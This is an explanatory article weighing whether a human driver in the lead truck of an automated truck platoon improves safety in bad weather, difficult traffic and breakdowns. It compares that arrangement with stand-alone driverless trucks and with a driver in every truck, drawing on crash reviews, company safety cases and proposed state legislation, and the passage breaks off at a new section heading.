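# Human-Led Truck Platoons: Does a Driver in the Lead Truck Improve Safety When Driverless Trucks Meet Bad Weather, Difficult Traffic or Breakdowns?

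## How a human-led truck platoon works

A human-led truck platoon is a group of trucks with a person in the front truck and nobody at the wheel of the trucks behind, which follow automatically. It falls between ordinary trucking, where every truck has a driver, and driverless trucking, where a truck travels alone with no person in control. Supporters argue that the person in front supplies judgement and practical help that automation still lacks in bad weather, in difficult traffic and when something breaks. They often combine two claims, that a lead driver makes a trip safer and that a lead driver lets freight move when a driverless truck would have waited. The second claim could be true even if the first is not.

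In a two-truck platoon on an interstate, a person drives the front truck and nobody is in the one behind. If heavy rain is falling some miles ahead, the lead driver can slow down, lengthen the distance to the traffic in front, or leave at the next exit. The follower will do much the same a moment later, provided its automation can work in that rain. If it cannot, the outcome depends on what the developer designed the follower to do by itself.

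### Levels, operating conditions and the stop of last resort

Driving automation is usually described using the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. The levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere a competent person could drive). At Level 1, the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but a person must still watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 4, an automated driving system does all the driving and handles its own failures without a person, but only within set conditions.

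The level describes the automation in use at a given moment, not the vehicle, so one platoon can have Level 2 in front and Level 4 behind. It also reflects the developer's intention, since no test can establish it, and a Level 4 follower with a test driver aboard is still Level 4. The label can depend on whom the designers hold responsible. In 2021, Mobility Engineering Tech's *Truck Platooning an Evolving Pathway to Full Autonomy* described a concept platoon from a study presented by the US road-safety regulator, in which no human controlled the following vehicle's steering or speed. The researchers classed it as Level 2 and made the lead driver fully responsible for overseeing the platoon. Companies that sell driverless followers generally call them Level 4.

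A Level 4 truck may or may not be able to drive itself in rain. That depends on its operating conditions (formally, its operational design domain), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which the developer designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is a system that works only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Level 4 also includes airport shuttles that have run on enclosed tracks for decades.

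Designs differ on whether a follower can drive itself outside a platoon. In *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels*, Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues (2022) specify a follower for ENSEMBLE, an EU-funded project of European truck makers and suppliers. This follower can drive itself only while it is "part of the platoon". Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, instead propose followers that learn the work in a platoon and later drive alone.

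When a Level 4 system reaches the edge of its operating conditions, or a part fails, it has to bring the truck to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. Ideally the truck leaves the traffic lane, parks on the shoulder, switches on its hazard lights and calls for help, but in a bad case it stops in its lane. Willemsen and colleagues warn that a follower may be forced into such a stop if the platoon splits, and they list a parking area, the hard shoulder and the traffic lane as places where it might end up. Lu and colleagues point out that even a truck standing on a highway shoulder is a hazard to other motorists.

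### Following, step by step

The front truck continuously sends its speed, position and braking data to the follower over a short-range radio connection, the vehicle-to-vehicle link. The follower's radar could measure the gap on its own, but it registers braking only once the truck ahead has begun to slow. A radio message can leave as soon as the driver presses the brake pedal. According to Connected Automated Driving's summary of the ENSEMBLE work, the link improves safety because the follower detects strong braking faster than it would with radar or cameras alone. SupplyChainBrain reported that in an earlier system from Peloton Technology, a Californian platooning company, the second truck braked within 0.1 second of the first.

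Engineers call this speed control cooperative adaptive cruise control, and *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (2025) treats it as the basis of modern platooning. Ordinary adaptive cruise control uses radar to hold a chosen gap, and the cooperative kind also uses the radio data. The controller compares the actual gap with the chosen one and applies the throttle or brakes to reduce the difference. A common type, the PID controller, responds to the size of the difference, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

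Designers usually set the target gap between trucks in seconds. *Final Version Functional specification for white-label truck* (Mascalchi, Willemsen and colleagues, 2022) specifies around 1.5 seconds where a driver in each truck remains responsible, because a person needs time to react. With automated followers it allows as little as 0.3 seconds, which is under nine metres at 65 miles an hour. The ENSEMBLE project never built that version, so the figure is theoretical, and wet roads, unequal brakes or a failing link between trucks would all require a longer gap.

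Each follower also has to steer along the path that the front truck took, because if it aimed at the rear doors of the trailer ahead, it would cut the inside of every bend. *A Scaled Three-Vehicle Platooning Platform* (2026) compares two standard steering methods during a lane change, using a model-sized vehicle that a human can operate and two automated followers. Pure Pursuit steers along an arc to a point some distance ahead on the path. The Stanley method corrects both the angle between the vehicle's heading and the path and the sideways distance from the front axle to the path. The experimenters also measured how disturbances travel down the line, because a swerve or drift by the leader can pass to the vehicles behind. For example, if a gust pushes the front truck towards the shoulder, a follower that tracks its path too closely will go there too.

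The follower still has to sense its surroundings, but it has less to detect than a driverless truck travelling alone. Josh Switkes, then Peloton's chief executive, explained the difference in Transport Topics' *Peloton to Develop System for Driverless Following Truck in Platooning* (2019). The follower has to keep to the front truck's path, avoid hitting that truck, and avoid anything that comes between the two. A stand-alone driverless truck must also scan the road far ahead and tell a floating trash bag from a stopped vehicle, for example, early enough to act. A heavy truck can need many hundreds of feet to stop on a wet road. In a platoon, the lead driver watches the road far ahead. Locomation, a Pittsburgh company with a similar design, gave its follower sensors to detect threats around it but left most of the high-level decisions to the person in front, according to Mobility Engineering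 Tech.

That division leaves some work the lead driver cannot easily do. A lane that was clear for the front truck may have a car in it by the time the second truck moves over. ENSEMBLE's list of situations therefore includes lane changes that start with a following truck as well as with the leader.

A cut-in occurs when another vehicle moves into the gap between two trucks. That vehicle is not part of the trucks' radio link, so the follower has to detect it with its own sensors. The follower then slows until it is a safe distance behind the vehicle, while the front truck draws ahead. Once the vehicle leaves, the follower can close up again. Li, Yu and Lu (2026), in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*, recommend that a follower give way to merging vehicles. In their example, the lead driver slows slightly to let a car join from an on-ramp.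 The follower should classify this as a deliberate courtesy and hold space open as well.

Li and colleagues also propose that the follower keep a running score of the lead driver's reliability, to allow for that driver's mistakes. Steady speed, proper signalling and sensible adjustment to the weather raise the score, and the follower can then travel closer. Erratic driving lowers it, and the follower drops back. On the rainy interstate, a lead driver would score well for leaving more room ahead and badly for speeding into fog. They have illustrated the scheme only with simulations.

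### Who is driving the front truck

Older platoons had a driver in every truck. In Peloton's PlatoonPro, a Level 1 system, the second driver steered while the system controlled the engine and brakes. ENSEMBLE's road demonstrations, with up to seven trucks of different brands, also kept a responsible driver in each cab. Results from these systems provide little evidence about driverless followers, because the driver in each following truck could see the road and take over.

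Peloton Technology (2019) then announced a Level 4 version without a driver in the second truck. A person would drive the lead truck normally, and the link would carry that person's steering, acceleration and braking to the following truck. IEEE Spectrum's *One Driver Steers Two Trucks With Peloton’s Autonomous Follow System* reported that the company was testing it on closed tracks at the time. Peloton ceased operations in 2021, according to Lu and colleagues. Locomation's convoys followed the same principle.

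Kratos, a defence contractor in San Diego, still uses the American design. In June 2026 its follower truck carried motor-racing equipment across the country behind a human-driven truck, but Trucking Dive reported that the follower had a safety driver on board. An earlier trial of Kratos equipment on Interstate 70 also had people in both driver's seats, according to AASHTO Journal's *Ohio DOT, Indiana DOT Help Test Autonomous Trucks*. Both trials tested how the second truck follows the first, but not what happens when the second cab is empty.

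Chinese companies instead use a front truck that is partly automated. KargoBot, which hauls bulk cargo in Inner Mongolia, sent a Level 4 truck 98 kilometres between Ordos and Baotou behind a Level 2 truck with a driver in it, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia's first cross-regional road test completes* (2025). With Level 2 engaged, the front truck steers itself and controls its speed while the driver supervises.

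It is less clear whether a person drives the lead truck in Pony.ai's platoons. In a November 2025 release, carried in AAP's *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup*, the company called the lead truck in its "1+4" platoon "human-driven". In April 2026 it announced permits for platoons on expressways around Beijing and Tianjin with "a safety operator in the lead vehicle" and no person in the following cabs, according to AAP's *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*. A safety operator normally watches an automated system and steps in when it errs, rather than driving the truck.

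A person driving the front truck makes every decision to slow for rain, but if automation drives it, the followers copy the automation, and human judgement plays a part only if the supervisor notices a problem and intervenes in time. A good safety record for one design is therefore weak evidence that the other is safe.

### What to compare a platoon with

Judging whether a lead driver makes the trip safer requires comparing the platoon with an alternative. The two loads heading into the rain could instead go on stand-alone driverless trucks, go on trucks that each have their own driver, or wait until the weather improves.

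Comparing platoons with stand-alone driverless trucks is the most direct test of what the lead driver adds, but only if both travel the same roads in the same weather. If a developer parks its stand-alone trucks during heavy rain but lets its platoons run, the platoons will drive more miles in dangerous conditions. They could then look worse in a simple comparison of crash rates even if the lead driver helps.

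A two-truck platoon has one fewer driver than two separately driven trucks. If the lead driver drives by hand, the front truck is much the same in both cases. Most of the difference is in the second truck, where sensors, software and a radio link replace a driver who can see the road. The lead driver may also have more to attend to than a driver travelling alone. A platoon could be safer than stand-alone driverless trucks but still less safe than two trucks with competent drivers.

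How a lead driver affects safety in the rain depends on what the driverless trucks would have done without one. If they would have stayed parked, the platoon should be compared with trucks covering the same miles after the rain clears, which is the comparison most easily left out. In an invented example, stand-alone driverless trucks have 5 crashes per million trips in the rain, platoons have 3 in the same rain, and trucks that wait have 1. The platoon cuts the risk by two-fifths compared with stand-alone trucks but triples it compared with waiting. Running the platoon instead of waiting gets the freight there sooner, but the fleet and other road users bear the added risk.

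Holding a load at a depot because of the forecast delays it but adds little danger, whereas a truck that stops on the shoulder mid-trip is exposed to passing traffic. In some weather, a lead driver does not help. SAE International lists white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice as conditions that a human driver may also be unable to manage.

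## The case for a driver in the lead truck

Lu and colleagues at the University of New Brunswick in Canada make the fullest argument for human-led platoons. In March 2026 they asked whether trucking should stop using human drivers altogether. They accept that driverless trucks already carry freight on some highways, but they think it is "not merely preferable but necessary" to keep a person involved for the foreseeable future. They would put that person in the lead truck of a platoon.

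### The argument from rare situations

Developers train object-recognition software on large collections of recorded driving, but, as Lu and colleagues write, "no dataset can comprehensively represent all possible real-world configurations". Engineers call the situations missing from the data the "long tail". Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that a truck will meet some of them if it drives far enough. For example, debris may fall from another vehicle, or a road crew may set up an unfamiliar traffic pattern. Combinations are harder still. A system that copes with roadworks and glare separately may fail when they occur together.

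Many automated trucks work out their position by matching lane markings and roadside features to a detailed map. Snow covers the markings, and ploughing can narrow a lane or shift it sideways, so the map no longer matches the road. On northern highways and roads to mines or oilfields, the map may be poor even without snow, the data connection may be unreliable, and help may be far away.

Lu and colleagues argue that a professional driver could often find a way through conditions that would force a driverless truck to stop, and stopping is dangerous even on the shoulder. Over thousands of hours, drivers learn things that are hard to write into software, such as how to read the texture of snow or the way the wind has drifted it. In a platoon, the following trucks benefit from that judgement too.

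Lu and colleagues see the arrangement as a step towards driverless trucking. Each follower would have the software to drive alone, but would start by driving behind a leader in ordinary highway conditions and leave the platoon once it was ready. Developers need many miles of driving to show that an automated truck is safer than a human driver, and a platoon would let them collect those miles with a person there to limit the danger. Lu and colleagues also expect the sight of a driver in front to reassure the public, which might speed up approval but would not make the trucks safer.

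They write that human oversight in winter driving can "preserve operational efficiency while mitigating risks". Efficiency here means keeping trucks running in the snow, so the phrase combines the claim about moving freight with the claim about safety.

### Earlier versions from Peloton, Locomation and Auburn

Peloton Technology used much the same argument to promote its driverless follower. "We see the human driver as the world's best sensor," its chief executive, Josh Switkes, told a 2019 conference, according to the news site Quartz. He added that only a driver aided by sensors was better. The next year Xiao, a Peloton engineer, wrote in *Human-led Truck Automation Uses the World's Best Perception Sensor* that a lead driver can pull over for an ambulance, obey a flagger's signals at roadworks and keep to a lane whose markings have disappeared. A later chief executive, Steve Boyd, added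 erratic drivers and changes in the weather to these examples, the trade magazine FleetOwner reported. At that stage Peloton was still testing its technology with a driver in each cab.

Xiao also described riding in one of Peloton's older platoons when a car cut across the front truck to reach an exit. The front truck's radar detected the car, and the system began to slow both trucks before the lead driver could react. This supports Switkes's point about combining radar with a human driver. But a fleet can fit radar and automatic braking to any truck, with or without a platoon.

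Locomation, the Pittsburgh company with a similar design, also presented its convoys as a division of labour. In a release about its safety self-assessment, it paired the "superior cognitive ability of a human driver" with the "super-human reaction times" of automation. Its chief executive, Çetin Meriçli, said the follower did not need to handle every rare situation because the driver in front would. In *Autonomous Convoy Developer Locomation Completes Initial Phase of Fleet Testing*, the trade journalist Park (2020) asked him what would happen if that driver fell asleep and drove off the road.

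Meriçli replied that the follower would normally keep to the planned route rather than the leader's path. If the lead driver deliberately did something unexpected, such as leaving the route, the driver might signal the follower to come too. This rule protects the follower if the lead driver falls asleep, but it weakens the case for having a lead driver, because a driver who sees debris in the lane has to steer around it and tell the follower to do the same, perhaps within a second or two. A follower that copied every movement would need no signal, but it would also copy the driver's mistakes. Meriçli said the company was still working on such cases.

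Locomation's early trial did not test the following truck in the conditions where a lead driver should matter most. Over eight days in 2020, the company carried 14 loads between Portland, Oregon, and Nampa, Idaho. The automation ran about half the time, and a safety driver in the second truck took over on difficult hills and curves. Meriçli joked that the company would not test in Oregon in midwinter, with eight feet of snow on a mountain pass. When its safety director described the company's safety work, Locomation had also not finished its safety case, the structured argument that its system was acceptably safe (Chaka, in *Our Approach to System Safety*).

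Auburn University's *Demonstration and Assessment of Highway/Vehicle Safety Factors for Automated Followers* made the same case in 2019. This proposal for a three-year study requested $4.97 million from the US Department of Transportation. The team wrote that human-led platoons have a "vital safety advantage" over stand-alone driverless trucks because the person driving the lead truck can deal with unexpected situations. They gave this as a reason for doing the study, which would have measured whether leading a platoon put the driver under more stress. They planned to have safety drivers in the following trucks on public roads.

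The department did not choose the project, and Auburn is not among the eight winners listed in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Secretary of Transportation Announces Automated Driving System Demonstration Grant Winners* (2019). The Eno Center for Transportation's *USDOT Announces Recipients of $60M in ADS Grants* reports that the competition drew 73 applications, so the rejection is little evidence against the idea. However, the "vital safety advantage" is the applicants' opinion, unsupported by any results from this proposal. Peloton was also one of the proposal's listed supporters.

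### What 53 crashes can and cannot show

Lu and colleagues support their argument with a review of 53 major truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026. They attributed 31 of the crashes (58.5%) to the truck driver and 13 (24.5%) to other vehicles. Mechanical failure and bad weather or surroundings each accounted for less than 10%.

The review's crashes, none of which involved a platoon, come from official investigations and news reports, which favour deadly and dramatic events. The review gives no rule for choosing crashes or assigning causes. It also doesn't count the miles that trucks drove without crashing, so it can't be used to calculate a crash rate. It leaves out every occasion when a driver saw trouble coming and avoided it, although the case for a lead driver depends on that skill.

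A platoon keeps a driver in the lead truck, although replacing every driver would be the obvious remedy if truck drivers cause most serious crashes. Lu and colleagues could argue that people and machines fail in different situations, with automation better at staying alert for hours and people better at making sense of unfamiliar situations. The individual crashes allow a rough check of this argument, and several of them fit it poorly.

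Lu and colleagues cite a 2021 crash on Interstate 65 in Alabama, which killed ten people, as an example of fatigue and inattention. They write that a truck driver did not react to a stationary queue. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, instead concluded in *Multivehicle Crash and Postcrash Fire on Interstate 65* (2023) that the probable cause was the unsafe speed of several vehicles in rain, with low visibility and a wet road. Both truck drivers involved had apparently braked and steered to avoid the collision. Neither had exceeded the legal limit on driving hours that day. One had slept for less than six hours, but the NTSB did not name fatigue as a cause.

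That driver, who was hauling cars, had held a commercial licence for 20 years, with no violations or crashes in the last ten. He had completed his employer's video training on driving in extreme weather. Yet he was driving at about 72 miles an hour in the rain, where the limit was 70. Under guidance the NTSB cites, commercial drivers should slow by a third on wet roads, which here meant about 47. A second truck behind him took a similar path off the road, hit a van and pushed it into the first truck. The two trucks were not a platoon, but an automated follower matching the first truck's speed would have reached the queue just as fast.

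Lu and colleagues class other weather crashes in their review as driver error too. In Michigan in January 2025, a truck lost control on an icy road and crossed the centre line. In Texas a year later, a truck skidded on a film of water. They list both under inexperience and poor judgement. This may be fair, since a driver can slow down for ice, but it helps to explain why weather accounts for so few crashes in their totals. They also want to rely on a driver's skill in these same conditions.

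A 2024 crash on Interstate 95 in North Carolina fits their description better. According to the NTSB's *Multivehicle Work Zone Collision and Postcrash Fire on Interstate 95* (2026), a truck driver failed to slow for a queue behind roadworks. At about 70 miles an hour, he hit a car moving at 7, and five people died. The day was clear and dry, and he had worked as a commercial driver since 2015. An automated system that monitors the road constantly might have prevented this crash. If the driver leading a platoon made the same mistake, the following truck would receive no braking message, because he would not have braked.

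A few of the review's crash labels look doubtful. The review attributes a rollover in British Columbia to illegal overtaking, but the headline of the article it cites gives brake failure as the cause. It also describes a tyre blowout in Iowa, but the cited headline refers to a wheel falling off. Moving the British Columbia crash out of the driver-error group would lower the truck drivers' share only to 57%, so errors of this size don't much change the main total. People probably cause most serious truck crashes, as expected when they do nearly all the driving. But nothing in the review indicates that a professional in the lead truck would judge rain or ice better than an automated system, or better than a dispatcher who keeps the trucks parked.

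### Testing the premises

The premise about rare situations is sound, since no developer can train a system on everything. But a lead driver can help with only some of these situations. As Xiao acknowledged, the following truck must still detect on its own a motorcycle or debris that enters the gap between the trucks. The lead driver may be unable to see such hazards.

Remoteness alone is a weaker reason for a lead driver than it first appears. Lu and colleagues themselves report that Kodiak, a developer of stand-alone driverless trucks, has been hauling sand with nobody aboard in the Permian Basin, a remote oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. The region gets little of the snow that makes northern roads difficult, so the case for a lead driver needs evidence from roads that are both remote and wintry.

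Peloton also expected human-led platoons to arrive first. In 2019 Switkes called trucks with no human oversight "a long way off". Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a person aboard in 2025, and Lu and colleagues report that it later passed 100,000 driverless miles. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Kodiak's trucks were completing the same route without their observers taking control, and that the company planned to remove the observers by the end of the year. Neither company needed a lead truck to get that far, so a lead driver is not "necessary" on highways like this one, although a route in Texas is a poor test of how driverless trucks would handle a Canadian winter.

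Stopping on the shoulder is dangerous for followers too. In Peloton's design, a follower that lost its radio link would guide itself until it could pull off the road and stop. A lead driver might prevent some stops by finding a way around an obstacle, but lost links and split platoons would cause others. Supporters give no figures for either effect, so it is unclear whether a platoon would leave fewer trucks on the shoulder.

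Lu and colleagues also describe the lead driver as a layer of "redundancy", as in aviation, where people back up automated systems. The 2021 study of concept platoons with a fully responsible lead driver partly tested this idea on paper and listed 57 hazards. Mobility Engineering Tech reported that suitable safety measures reduced most of them to the lowest risk rating but left a few above it. One of these was a cyber-attack on the following truck's communications, which an alert lead driver may be unable to stop.

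The idea that followers will eventually drive without a lead truck predates Lu and colleagues' paper. Sporrer, in *AEV Summit*, quoted Meriçli saying that Locomation would use its convoys to "further perfect and further validate" its technology for full autonomy. In a roadmap, Meriçli (2020) scheduled convoy sales for 2021, driverless followers for 2023 and full highway autonomy for 2024. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Locomation had cut most of its non-engineering staff by early 2023, though its money troubles do not show that the technical plan was wrong.

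Following a leader may not prepare a truck to drive alone, though, because the lead driver watches the road far ahead. A follower could cover a million miles and get little practice at that task. Developers could fill part of the gap by recording data from sensors on the front truck and checking how the software would have responded. They would still need to test the truck alone before removing its leader.

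Most of the case therefore depends on whether a professional driver makes better decisions than the automation in unusual conditions, and there is little direct evidence on that. Li and colleagues, two of whom helped make the original argument, concede that the ways drivers adapt can border on risky. In their simulation of a follower that drops back from an erratic leader, a half-second lapse at about 100 kilometres an hour widened the gap from around 28 metres to 37 or 38.

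The extra distance gives the follower more time to brake. But once the gap has opened, the follower settles back to the leader's speed. If the lead driver sped into fog, the follower would enter it just as fast, a third of a second later. Li and colleagues say that a follower should also be ready to intervene, but they simulated only the change in distance. They call for studies with professional drivers, in simulators and on real roads.

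## The cases for no lead driver and for a driver in every truck

A human-led platoon needs a follower that can run with nobody in its cab but still benefits from a person in the truck ahead. Two rival positions are incompatible with this arrangement. Aurora, Kodiak, PlusAI and Waabi are developing driverless trucks that need no leader. Some unions and safety groups want a qualified person in every heavy truck, which a platoon with an empty follower does not provide.

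### Why developers leave out the lead driver

Automation does not get tired or look at a phone, and a lead driver may do both. Developers have in mind crashes like the one in North Carolina in 2024, in which a truck driver failed to slow for a queue. They also dispute that a person is needed to watch the road far ahead. Aurora says in its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) that its long-range lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, can track objects more than 450 metres away, which a truck travelling at 65 miles an hour takes about 15 seconds to cover.

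Aurora also studied fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. It simulated the 29 crashes in which its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, and concluded that the system would have prevented all of them. The study included only crashes that people had failed to avoid, so it could not reveal new kinds of crash that automation might cause. Like Lu and colleagues' crash review, it also leaves out the crashes that drivers avoided.

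Aurora responds to the problem of rare situations by arguing that a truck need not recognise something to avoid it. For example, nobody trained its software to detect aircraft, but Aurora expects it to track a helicopter landing on the highway as an unidentified object and steer around it. The company accepts that some situations will be both unforeseen and unsafe, and counts them as part of the remaining risk. The helicopter is a fairly easy case because the truck is right to go around it, whereas it would have to understand a road worker's improvised hand signal.

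Aurora does not send its trucks out in conditions that their system is not designed to handle, such as icy roads. If conditions worsen during a trip, the truck slows down or looks for a place to stop. Aurora has marked "preferred pullover" spots on the frontage roads beside the highway, so that a truck in trouble can often avoid stopping on a busy shoulder. This partly answers the objection that driverless trucks create a hazard whenever they cannot continue, although a truck with a serious fault may not reach one of these spots.

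Aurora relies on backup steering, braking, power, communication and computing to handle mechanical and electronic faults. Software checks these systems constantly and starts a planned response when one fails. After a tyre blowout, for example, the system identifies the damaged tyre, checks what still works and pulls over when it can. A follower in a platoon needs much of the same equipment, because the lead driver cannot repair its brakes or steering from the truck in front.

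### Remote staff who advise but do not drive

People can still help stand-alone trucks remotely. Aurora's remote assistance specialists can see a truck's sensor feeds and suggest actions, for example at an unusual road closure. They cannot steer, brake or accelerate the truck, and it follows a suggestion only if its own software finds a safe way to do so.

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked Aurora how this works. Interiano (2026) replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if no specialist answers a call, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A slow or broken connection should therefore delay the freight without endangering anyone. Aurora also says that an outsider cannot take over the truck by sending it steering or braking commands, because the system accepts none remotely. A platoon is more exposed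 because its follower acts on braking and speed data that arrive by radio.

Markey also asked how often trucks call for help, how long they wait and how many trucks each specialist looks after. Interiano said only that the frequency "varies", and gave no waiting times or ratio. When asked to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, he repeated that the specialists do not drive and did not say whether there had been any such events.

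PlusAI, which plans to start commercial driverless service in 2027, reported that 85.2% of its trips in the first half of 2026 needed no remote assistance (Walford, 2026, in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Roughly one trip in seven did need it. The figure doesn't separate routine confirmations from cases where a truck was stuck, but it suggests that PlusAI's trucks still depend on people fairly often.

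The specialists can get tired too. Those at Aurora work 12-hour shifts, with breaks and fatigue training. They need an ordinary driving licence rather than a commercial one, although some used to drive the company's test trucks. Aurora guards against bad advice by having the truck check it. But a truck often requests help because it cannot interpret the scene, and that is when its check may be least reliable.

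### How a safety case turns the argument into claims and evidence

Developers assemble these arguments into a safety case. Aurora's starts with the claim that "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads." The company divides that claim into five narrower ones, and divides those again until each is specific enough for a team to support with evidence.

| Principle | What Aurora has to show | Example from its trucks |
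|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The truck is acceptably safe when everything works | Merging, changing lanes, passing roadworks |
| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when something fails | Pulling over after a tyre blowout |
| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and corrects the safety problems it identifies | Investigating a rise in hard braking |
| Resilient | The truck is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | Staying still after a collision so that rescuers can approach |
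| Trustworthy | The company itself is fit to run the trucks | Protecting staff who report safety concerns |

One of the narrower claims is that the company monitors safety by measuring and analysing safety indicators. When Aurora introduced the framework, it explained that the evidence for a claim can include test results, peer reviews and audits.

The safety claims a company has to support depend on whether an operator is at the wheel. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for automated driving with an operator and almost 500 without one. When the operator is removed, the company no longer has to show that this person is well trained and can take control in time, but it has to show that the truck can handle everything the operator was there to catch.

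A platoon developer would have to show both that the lead driver is competent to lead and that the follower can protect itself whenever the driver cannot help. Having a lead driver might reduce the evidence needed that the follower can see far ahead or interpret unusual situations. The developer would still have to show that the follower can stop safely alone after losing its leader.

The weak point of a safety case is who decides whether it is good enough. At Aurora, a board of senior leaders reviews the evidence and approves the launch. If the system fails to meet a requirement, the risk can be "resolved, mitigated, or ultimately accepted" by that board. The company has published the top four levels of its framework, so outsiders can read many of the claims but cannot check the evidence for them.

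Aurora commissioned an outside review of its safety case in early 2026 from Edge Case, a safety-engineering company. After three months, Edge Case found the safety case well structured and in line with industry practice. It examined the structure of the whole case but only a sample of the claims, which it chose itself. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case says he has no role in selecting projects or influencing reports. The review is better evidence than Aurora's word alone, but not as good as a regulator's inspection.

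### What Kodiak's 93% measures

In September 2026 Kodiak announced that its readiness score for driverless long-haul trucking had reached 93%. According to Kodiak AI (2026), the score is the percentage of claims and evidence in the company's safety case that are "materially complete". It does not measure the share of situations the truck can handle or how its safety compares with a human driver's. Heavy Duty Trucking pointed out that the score is Kodiak's own measure, not an independent rating.

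The unfinished items matter more than the percentage. If a safety case had 500 equally weighted items, a score of 93% would leave 35 unfinished. Those could be minor documents, or they could include the test of whether the truck can still brake after a computer fails. Kodiak said its remaining work was mostly final engineering checks, which are important. A score can also fall when a company discovers a new hazard, because that adds items to the list.

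The score also applies to only one kind of operation. In November 2025, Kodiak's industrial trucks in the Permian Basin had a score of 100%, but its long-haul score was 78%, according to Kodiak's *Best of 2025*. The long-haul score rose to 84% by February 2026, 91% by July and 99% by the end of October, according to *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The report said Kodiak would launch only once the safety case was complete. On 1 December, the company was still approaching its first driverless highway service, according to Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026).

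PlusAI reported a similar score of 93.4% for the first half of 2026. The two scores cannot be used to rank the companies, because each company writes its own list of claims and decides when an item is complete. Even a score of 100% would mean only that a developer considered its own argument complete.

### The case for a driver in every truck

The Teamsters, a union that represents many US truck drivers, have pursued this case largely through state legislation. They backed two California bills, AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024, that would have required a trained human safety operator in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that existing state regulation was sufficient. The union also supported a narrower bill, AB 33, which lawmakers took up in 2025. As introduced, it would have banned self-driving vehicles from delivering goods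 directly to homes and businesses without a human safety operator. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer groups and insurers, has also called for a licensed driver in automated trucks.

The two vetoed bills would have required two people for a two-truck platoon, because a follower is a heavy self-driving vehicle. This would have removed the platoon's labour saving and much of the commercial reason for running one.

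The safety argument for a driver in every truck starts with the damage a heavy truck can do. A loaded truck in the United States can weigh 80,000 pounds, and the people it endangers are mostly in other vehicles and had no say in the experiment. Supporters can fairly ask the developers to prove that an empty cab is safe and to let someone else judge the proof, because the companies write the claims, gather the evidence and approve the result themselves. Aurora did not provide basic figures on remote assistance when a senator asked for them.

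The developers' test procedures support the case for a driver in every truck. Aurora's test trucks carry an operator with a commercial licence, who is responsible for the safety of everyone in and around the truck and can take over immediately. A second person sometimes watches a display of what the system perceives. As of February 2026, Aurora had not yet begun service without an observer, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026). The companies evidently regard a trained person in the cab as a useful safeguard while they are unsure of the system. They disagree with the unions about when that person can be removed and who should decide.

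A driver can also use automatic braking and lane-keeping, which would address some lapses of attention. Aurora's simulations of 29 crashes compare its system with the human-driven trucks on the road at the time. A harder test would compare it with an experienced driver in a truck with the best available driver assistance. If the assisted driver proved safer than a driverless truck travelling alone or one following a human-driven truck, the case for a driver in every truck would be strong.

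The weakest part of the case for a driver in every truck is the assumption that the driver will be careful and alert. Drivers speed in rain and fail to notice queues, and someone who only supervises a reliable system may stop paying attention. Each added driver is also another person who can be hurt in a crash. Both sides have a stake in the outcome. The Teamsters have jobs to protect, and Aurora, which lost $816 million in 2025, needs trucks that earn money without drivers.

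### Waiting, help on the spot and one driver for several trucks

The case for a lead driver is strongest if waiting out bad conditions is unacceptable. Developers of stand-alone driverless trucks consider waiting acceptable and tolerate the delays. Phoenix Chamber's *Aurora triples driverless network to 10 routes* (2026) reports that bad weather restricted Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, before the company cleared its trucks for rain, fog and heavy wind. A lead driver might have kept some of that freight moving, but would prevent less delay as stand-alone trucks become able to handle more weather.

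Waiting improves safety only if someone recognises the danger in time and commercial pressure does not make the operating limits too loose. A person in the cab does not guarantee either. US rules already require commercial drivers to stop when conditions become dangerous enough, yet a truck driver in the 2021 Alabama crash was going too fast for the rain. A lead driver is most useful when trouble appears mid-trip and the platoon must either stop somewhere exposed or continue slowly to a safer place.

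The three positions also differ in how close help is to a stopped truck. Aurora's remote staff can advise on a blocked road but cannot look under a trailer or set out warning triangles. A driver in each cab can do both within minutes. A lead driver can too, but may take longer, because the driver has to park the front truck before walking to the follower, which may have stopped a long way back. Neither a remote adviser nor a lead driver is likely to save the second truck from a danger that develops in a second or two, so its own automation has to react.

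Supporters of a driver in every truck reject the idea that one person can be responsible for several heavy vehicles. Aurora avoids this problem in principle by making each truck responsible for its own driving, so the number of trucks per specialist affects delays more than safety. It has not published that number, so outsiders cannot judge this. A platoon demands more of a person, because the lead driver has to drive or supervise one truck while staying ready to help another that is out of direct sight. If the following truck can operate safely without the lead driver's attention, much of the argument made by developers of stand-alone driverless trucks applies to it too. Otherwise, its safety depends on how much the lead driver can notice and do from the truck in front.

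## Can one driver look after the trucks behind?

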